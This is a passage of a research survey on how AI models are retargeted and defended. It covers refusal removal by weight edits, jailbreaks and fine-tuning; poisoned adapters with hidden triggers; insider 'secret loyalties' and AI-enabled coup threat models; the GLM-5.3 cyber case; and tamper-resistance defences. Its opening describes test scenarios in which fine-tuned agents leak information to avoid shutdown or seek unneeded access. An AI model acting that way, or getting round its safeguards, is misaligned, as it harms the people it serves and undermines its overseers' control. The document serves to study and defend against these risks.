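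Askin and colleagues found that the type of task mattered more than the subject. For example, learning to tutor badly in medicine would tend to affect tutoring in finance more than summaries of medical articles. Both results look more like a habit tied to certain situations than a general aim. But an agent with a harmful aim might also act on it only in some contexts, and a request for a summary offers fewer chances to do harm, so the results don't settle the question.

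Lowet and Kurzeja gave models a simulated email account and a chance to leak embarrassing information in order to complete a task or avoid being shut down. The constitutional adapters almost eliminated the leaks. These tests are better evidence of how a model acts than a conversation is, but a single leak doesn't show what an agent would work towards over a long period.

A more informative test would follow the agent through long tasks. Suppose a fine-tuned model's answers express a desire for power. Researchers could give it several unrelated jobs in a simulated company, such as fixing software and paying invoices, each lasting hundreds of steps. Every job would include chances to gain access to systems the agent doesn't need, and equally easy chances to do damage that brings no access. An agent that pursued power should take the access and mostly pass up the damage. If the researchers blocked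 one way of gaining access, it should look for another, and it should stay polite when open hostility would get it caught. A model with only a hostile manner should misbehave whenever it has the opportunity, without working towards the same outcome in every job.

The original model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data should be given the same jobs, to show how often ordinary agents take access they don't need. Testing the original model with instructions to play a power-hungry character would also help, because a model might keep up such a role for hundreds of steps and do as much damage as one with a goal of its own. Giving the agents a different role partway through could help tell the two apart, since only a goal should persist after the instructions change. A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because a fine-tuned model that had lost the ability to plan would fail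 to pursue anything for long.

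## Does a redirected agent keep its skills?

An agent that no longer refuses harmful requests is more dangerous only if it can still do difficult things. Researchers check this by testing the same model before and after the change, on both ordinary and harmful tasks.

### Willing but unable

Many early tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, failed to distinguish a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that most earlier automatic graders gave high scores to models that were willing to answer but couldn't do so usefully.

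Suppose a harmful task has five steps, and one wrong step ruins it. The original model attempts only 10 of 100 such tasks, but it gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing a task it attempts is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An edit then makes the model attempt 95 of the tasks but lowers its accuracy to 60% per step. Its chance of finishing each task it attempts falls to 0.6⁵, or 8%.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing an attempted task | Tasks finished |
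|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90% | 59% | 6 |
| Edited, skills damaged | 95 | 60% | 8% | 7 |
| Edited, skills intact | 95 | 90% | 59% | 56 |

The damaged model complies with 95% of requests but finishes hardly any more tasks than the original. The example assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes, but a good agent sometimes does.

Real models can also stop refusing a task without doing it well. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as maths, where answers are easy to check. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals to answer maths questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Similarly, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which editing a model to remove one direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on security tasks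 only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### What does removing refusals cost?

Removing one direction can leave a model's scores on standard tests almost unchanged. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that this edit cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 99% to 2%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, fell from 68.5 to 68.0.

Young tested ten open-weight models, some of them from 2026, and measured their knowledge, maths, programming and instruction-following. Others had already published edited versions of some of them. One edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of 972 harmful requests, compared with 89.9% for the original, and its average ability changed by less than one point.

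Heavier edits did more damage. One of them lowered Gemma 4 31B's scores by an average of 21.4 points, and the model still refused about a fifth of the harmful requests. The same kind of edit lowered another model's scores by 8.1 points. People who make these edits often check for damage by measuring how much the edit shifts the first word of the model's replies to harmless requests. Young found that keeping this shift small did not guarantee that the model kept its abilities.

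Skill at tasks with many steps may decline most. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) argues that maths is especially sensitive because a small disturbance early in the reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. An agent's tasks are often longer than a maths problem, so they need separate tests.

### Tests on agents

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built *AgentHarm* to measure both refusal and competence. They wrote 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variants with more or less guidance bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight software tools, often in a particular order. The tools are simulated, so an agent that completes a task does no real damage.

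A refusal usually scores zero, while an agent that attempts the task earns partial credit for each thing it gets right, such as emailing the correct address. Every harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows how well the agent performs when it has little reason to refuse.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, plain request | 85.2% | 48.9% |
| Refusals, with a jailbreak | 16.7% | 13.6% |
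| Harm score, plain request | 13.5% | 48.4% |
| Harm score, with a jailbreak | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| Score on harmful tasks it didn't refuse, with a jailbreak | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Score on harmless twins it didn't refuse | 82.0% | 89.9% |

The last two rows are close for both models, so the jailbreak seems to have left most of their skill intact. Some of GPT-4o's shortfall may have been leftover caution, since it sometimes began a task and then wrote a respectful message instead of an abusive one. The comparison is imperfect because the average excludes tasks a model still refused, which may have been unusually hard or easy. Andriushchenko and colleagues also describe the tasks as relatively easy, so the scores reflect basic skill with tools and not the ability to run a serious criminal operation.

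*AgentHarm* used prompts to attack the models. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) instead edited the weights of two Llama 3.1 models to remove the refusal direction. It gave the edited models simulated email, files and cryptocurrency wallets, along with real web search.

| Model | Harmful tasks done before | After | Harmless tasks done before | After |
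|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 21 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The original 70B model refused seven harmful tasks and finished 18 of the 21 it attempted. After the edit it attempted all 28 and finished 26, so it showed no loss of skill on the harmful tasks. Both original models had refused all 28 requests in ordinary chat. Their safety training evidently carried over poorly to acting as agents, and much of the harmful behaviour required no edit.

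Both models did slightly worse on the harmless tasks. Lermen and colleagues say the drop was not significant, but a test with 24 tasks could easily miss a real loss of 20 percentage points. In some tasks, the only evidence of success was the agent's own report.

More capable models seem to lose less of their skill when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on five sets of science questions, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. A preliminary test on an agent task showed a loss of 40%, so losses may be larger on longer tasks. The losses tended to grow with the amount of text a jailbreak added to the request, and an edit to the weights avoids this source of loss because it adds no text.

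### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Removing refusals shows what a model will do with the skills it has, but a well-funded attacker could also train it further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion weights, in August 2025, its researchers studied how dangerous such an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

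The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. It practised specialist biology tasks with a web browser, and hacking-competition challenges with a browser and a command line.

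They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the version fine-tuned on biology beat the experts' score of about 20%. It was weaker at practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested, including o3, scored below PhD scientists' median of 42% on a test of finding errors in published lab procedures. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that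 studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

Any gain from the cybersecurity training on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model finished 3 points behind o3. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

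Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. So many attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but repeated failures would make an intruder on a live system easier to notice.

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. It also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

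OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The comparison probably overstated the added risk, because the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same training. But the researchers' training data was limited and their agent software was simple, so a determined attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than they did.

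Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging each release against existing models could allow a series of small improvements to reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. The scores from 2025 are also a poor guide to newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, whose cybersecurity results appear in the next section.

### Side effects of steering and fine-tuning

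A fixed steering vector shifts a model's activations in the same way at every word, even when the text is unrelated to the intended behaviour. Lowet and Kurzeja cite earlier studies in which such vectors worked unreliably across inputs, made models worse at unrelated tasks and often did no better than a written instruction.

The side effects vary by skill. The constitutional adapters that made Lowet and Kurzeja's model worse at coding and using software tools left its general knowledge and maths almost unchanged. Tests of knowledge and maths would therefore have missed the losses that matter most to an agent, even though maths is supposedly a sensitive test.

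Fine-tuning can make a model so specialised that it stops giving sensible answers to anything else. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on tasks that called for a single letter or a yes or no sometimes answered the unsafe requests the same way, and an automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

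After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 78% to 87% on them. Its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%, but at least part of that rise probably came from counting one-letter replies that could not help anyone do harm.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, measures of its safety can disagree. As the researchers trained the smallest model on general instructions, its rate of harmful answers fell but its rate of compliance rose. Results also depend on when safety is measured, because it generally got worse early in training and then recovered.

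Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should fine-tune towards a specific, measurable ability and report the coherence of the model's answers alongside its safety scores. Studies of attacks also need to report coherence, because a model that stops refusing requests may only be producing gibberish.

### Releasing an ability or adding one

An attacker may want an ability that safety training has blocked, or one that the model never had. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compared three versions of Llama 3.3 70B on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The original scored 0.87, a version without refusals scored 0.81, and a version with further fine-tuning scored 1.41. Only the further fine-tuning improved performance, although the scores can't show whether it taught the model new chemistry or helped it use what it had learned in pretraining.

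A tiny change can unlock an ability the model already has, but it can add very little knowledge. A refusal direction comes from the model's own activations, so it can't supply facts that the model lacks. A direction of 4,096 numbers is only about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, or a few pages of text. A 100-megabyte adapter can hold far more, but someone has to collect the training data and train the adapter on it.

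An agent that lacks certain facts may not hold an attacker back for long, because it can look them up. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving it a browser. Skills were harder to add, and even OpenAI's training methods barely improved the model's hacking. Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a defence covered later, so that an attacker can extract less of it.

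The harm a tiny edit can do therefore depends mostly on the model it is applied to. As models become more capable, the same kind of edit releases more dangerous abilities.

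## Who could misuse this, and what has happened so far?

Anyone who wants to misuse a model by retargeting it needs access to a capable model and a way to change what it pursues. The change can cost less than a few hundred dollars, so who can do it depends largely on who has access to a capable model.

| Who | What they can reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Users of an open-weight model | All the weights | The model's limited abilities and the cost of hardware |
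| Customers of a fine-tuning service | Training on data they upload | The developer can screen the data and close the account |
| Thieves of weights | All the weights of a closed model | The developer's security |
| Insiders at a developer | The weights of a model that other people trust | Colleagues and internal checks |
| People who share poisoned adapters | Only the adapter | Somebody else has to install it |

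Users of open-weight models have the most freedom, because they can apply any of the methods in the earlier sections, try again after each failure and keep their requests private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) points out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts. Hardware is still an obstacle with the largest models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 320 billion weights takes up 640 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal can rent suitable machines, or pay a company that already runs a modified model.

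Customers of a fine-tuning service can remove refusals too, as the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, but the developer keeps the weights and can monitor how each customer uses the modified model and shut that model off. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams monitor and block attackers who use them.

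A thief who copied a closed model's weights would escape the developer's monitoring and have a stronger model than any open one. Stealing the weights would be much harder than retargeting the model. An adapter that removes refusals can fit in one or two email attachments, while a leading model's weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes inside a guarded network. Even so, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights.

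Someone can retarget another person's agent by sharing a poisoned adapter. Suppose a company downloads an adapter that improves its model's invoice processing. The adapter's maker could also have trained it to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. The company's tests would probably miss this, because none of the test invoices would contain the phrase, and the adapter is a file of numbers with no readable instructions. Saxena's experiment with a formatting instruction showed that a trigger can confine misbehaviour in this way, although the trigger worked less often than a thief would want.

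### Insiders and secret loyalties

Insiders can alter a model that millions of people or a whole government already trust. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this could help a small group seize power. Past coup leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some failed because too many refused. If AI systems could do their work, a would-be ruler would no longer need their consent.

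Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A few people at a leading developer could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design or hacking. Or insiders could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems appear to serve their users but advance the interests of one person or group.

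Davidson and colleagues argue that someone with control over training could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests. Developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, so the model could pass the loyalty on to later systems. Governments and armed forces could then adopt those systems because they trust the developer. Since many institutions may rely on the same few models, one hidden change could reach all of them, and the systems could act together when an opportunity came. The argument depends on AI capable enough to run important parts of a state and on institutions handing over those jobs without adequate checks. It is a forecast, and Davidson and colleagues do not present a case in which it has happened.

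A chief executive could in principle order a full training run to give a model a secret loyalty, but a small change would need fewer conspirators. One engineer could train an adapter on a single processor and merge it into the model's weights after the developer had finished its safety tests. The altered file would have the same size and format as the original, and the change could be small compared with the effect of an ordinary round of training.

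It is less clear that a small change could stay hidden. A language model already has a concept of any famous politician, so a short specification might be enough to make it loyal to one. Hiding that loyalty is harder, because the model also has to learn when to behave normally. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that models learn broad lessons more easily than narrow ones, so a crude attempt at a secret loyalty might show up as general misbehaviour. A trigger phrase would help to contain the misbehaviour, but responding to a phrase is much simpler than pursuing a person's interests over months without prompting. No experiment described so far has installed a lasting goal of that kind.

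An insider has already redirected a deployed chatbot by simpler means. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users quickly noticed, and the company could find the change by reading the instructions. Reading them would not have revealed a change to the model's weights.

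### The case of GLM-5.3

The best-documented case of misuse risk from an open-weight model is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime.

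In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on CyberGym but higher on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write code that exploits real flaws.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added protections that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model.

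Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under a licence that allows modification. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that in August a Californian company launched a modified copy without the usual refusals, which would be within days of the weights' release. The company markets it to security teams whose work other models refuse to do.

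CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

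In another of the report's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote 50 working exploits for known web browser flaws in 410 attempts, or about 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged in April to be too dangerous for general release, wrote 56. A difference of six could easily be chance, so on this test an open-weight model had roughly caught up with a closed one in under five months. But once a software maker fixes a known flaw, an exploit for it works only against people who have not installed the fix.

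Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous and its own products are safe. The finding about weak safeguards deserves particular caution, because Anthropic chose both the attacks and the comparison. But other organisations have supported the finding about ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

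*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a longer kind of test that the security company Irregular ran. Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Those scenarios were different, so the two results can't be compared to measure progress, but they suggest that the earlier failures are no longer a reliable guide to what models can do.

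Irregular used the version Z.ai released, and the model refused none of the tasks. An attacker may therefore not need to remove any safety training for this kind of hacking. Retargeting matters more when the released model refuses.

Some of the model's apparent skill may also come from memory. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts the researchers examined. The model would not have that help with private software it had never seen.

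### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals do not have to make one. In July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The count is a poor measure of how much harm these models do, because it relies on the makers' labels and does not show how many of the models are capable, how many are near-copies or how many people use them for crime.

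Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests was not necessarily designed for either. In early October the company removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that the copy's maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Other modified copies remained, and Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had treated them differently.

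The developer of one tool for removing safety training told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". The developer calls safety training censorship and argues that removing it does not make a model's use malicious. This agrees with the evidence that removing a model's refusals does not give it a harmful goal of its own. Whether people should distribute such models is still an open question, because criminals can use them too. Wright cites a test by the news site TechCrunch in which the Californian company's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

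Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards anyway, but that making modified models available to everyone is a different matter. Sharing helps people who have the motive but not the skill or patience to remove the safeguards themselves. Arditi, who helped identify the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow these models.

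### Have serious attacks followed?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the October 2026 post "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that warnings about open-weight models had been exaggerated. In April, people had discussed Claude Mythos Preview as though its release would destabilise society. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, then reached a similar level of ability. More than a month later, Lambert found little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert reproduced the post's main passage in a follow-up, Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

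Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. Security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. Lambert also argued that people warning about open-weight models had made a testable prediction, that current models would cripple important computer systems on an unprecedented scale, and that the evidence so far was against it.

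Within weeks, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and some organisations took their sites offline while they installed fixes. Security experts called the wave of disclosures "Black October". Wright does not trace the flaws to a modified open-weight model. On 30 October Lambert wrote that the original argument still largely held, but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert also conceded that "fine" had been a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software.

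An exploit is only one part of an attack, which helps to explain why capable models have not immediately caused disasters. Lambert gives the example of researchers at Epoch AI, who used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to lure people to the page, steal valuable files and make money from them without getting caught.

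In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that cybercrime is an economy of specialists in which no single task is the main bottleneck, so a model that helps with many tasks at once could change it deeply. Saxe describes criminals supervising teams of hacking agents that break into networks and extend their access with little human attention, while nobody outside can monitor the model.

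The lack of public evidence may also reflect how hard misuse is to detect, especially with open-weight models. Saxe's examples of criminals already working this way come from Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude, which Anthropic could write because it could see how customers used the model. Criminals who run a modified model on their own machines leave no such record, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Axios mentions one reported case from August, in which researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

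The collapse of hospitals or power grids would be obvious even if attackers hid their use of these models, so Lambert's observation is good evidence against the most extreme predictions about the first months after release. It is weaker evidence about smaller crimes such as theft and fraud, which could rise steadily without being noticed, and about what attackers will do once they have had time to build these models into their operations.

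### What does a release add to existing risks?

The dispute is partly about which baseline to use when judging risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines or other existing tools. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if thousands of videos already do.

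Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Researchers should identify the threat, the existing level of risk and the existing defences. They should then look for evidence of additional risk, consider how easily people can defend against it, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low because such tools already existed and defenders could use the models as well.

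That judgement concerned the models of 2024, which could not do what GLM-5.3 does, but the method still applies. Suppose criminals break into 100 organisations a month with existing tools, and a new open-weight model would raise that to 160 if nobody responded. If defenders used the same model to prevent 40 of the break-ins, the total would be 120. The marginal risk would be 20 break-ins a month, even if criminals used the model in nearly all 120. The marginal risk could also change over time, because criminals might benefit at once while defenders were still fixing their software, and the total might later fall below 100.

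Defenders also benefit from capable models. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped leading US models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, which refused less.

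Saxe argues that defenders can also gain more from AI than attackers. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI may add less to what they can do. But defenders have to act on their advantage, because a fix protects only the people who install it and an attacker needs only one flaw left open.

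The choice of comparison can also hide the gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. If each release made attackers 10% more successful, twelve releases would make them about three times as successful, though no single release would look alarming.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. The gap is the time defenders have to find and fix flaws with a new closed model before criminals have an equivalent without safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2, released in June, as a rival to the latest US models. CAISI's tests put its overall ability level with a US model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability level with one released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind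 on cyber* bases that figure on GLM-5.3's score on an index compiled by Epoch AI. The two cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap shrank between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

A shorter gap between closed and open-weight models leaves less time for repairs. Suppose defenders need four months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find. With a gap of a year, they would finish eight months before an open-weight model could find the same flaws. With a gap of six months, they would finish two months before, and with a gap of three months, attackers could find the flaws a month before the repairs were complete.

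It also weakens the case for restricting any one model, because withholding a model delays attackers only briefly if another developer will soon release something similar. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should put more effort into securing their systems than into keeping dangerous models away from criminals. Saxe wants developers to give defenders wide access to the best closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse. Under either proposal, releasing a more capable open-weight model could still do harm, because the more safeguards on closed models restrain attackers, the more those attackers gain from an equally capable open model.

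In a podcast with Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, the AI researcher Florian Brand said that developers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks before releasing its weights, as the maker of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did in October. Exclusive access also has commercial value, so a delay is not necessarily a safety measure. If repairs took four months, a two-week delay would cover about an eighth of that time.

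## Can retargeting be prevented, detected or regulated?

Delaying a release protects people only until the weights come out. After that, anyone with a copy can train or edit the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards built into an open-weight model cannot prevent such changes, but they can increase the computing time, data and skill required. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights.

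A defence can raise an attacker's costs only so far. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no attacker will spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because for that money the attacker could train a separate model with no safeguards. A defence also has to leave the model useful, which rules out overwriting the weights with random numbers, even though that would stop all misuse.

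### Rehearsing attacks during training

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them. It starts from a model that has already had some training to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects. The training procedure then fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checks how well the copy predicts dangerous text. It adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will do worse, and repeats this 750 times. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise:

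λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy's predictions on dangerous text are still uncertain, and L_retain is low when the original still handles harmless text well. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded large errors in the attacked copy, the model learned to make its errors rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fall again. Rewarding uncertainty instead of large errors disrupted the whole simulated attack.

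TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The test used multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. RMU, an earlier "unlearning" method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, was tested for comparison.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
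|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

*Scores after attacks are averages over all the attacks. Lower is safer, except in the last column.*

The attacks recovered most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

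### Repeating the tests

Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked the released TAR model again, along with a model protected by a similar method (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They found that small changes to the test were enough to defeat both defences.

In one experiment, they reran three of Tamirisa and colleagues' own attacks five times each, using the original code but different random choices in each run. The original results fell within the range they found. But for all three attacks, the most successful run raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

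An average hides this weakness because an attacker can keep only the best result. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success, and one who tries ten times has an 89% chance, even though most attempts fail.

Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because TAR made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, with early updates large enough to ruin the model. Attacks that avoided this instability succeeded much more reliably.

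The defence had not always removed the knowledge in the first place. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on questions in the standard test format, but above 45% on the same questions in its normal chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected version without this fault, but this version often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 74.4% before the defence. It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests on one safety test, up from 4.3%, perhaps because the extra training had undone some of its earlier training to refuse.

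Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. One standard safe rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools could not open the safe in 15 minutes. A developer could similarly report which kinds of fine-tuning a model withstood, for how long and over how many attempts.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, trying nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and tampering, they searched 40 settings for the most harmful result, and counted it only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

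Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but that model's general score had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In a smaller test, the same attack brought a model with 70 billion weights to 0.93 and its 8-billion-weight counterpart to 0.83, so size gave no protection.

Defences did better against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned one defence, Booster, it cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. It would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards, since the tuned defences all failed against the full-strength attack.

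### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training and unlearning both try to suppress something the model has already learned. Developers can instead remove the relevant text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

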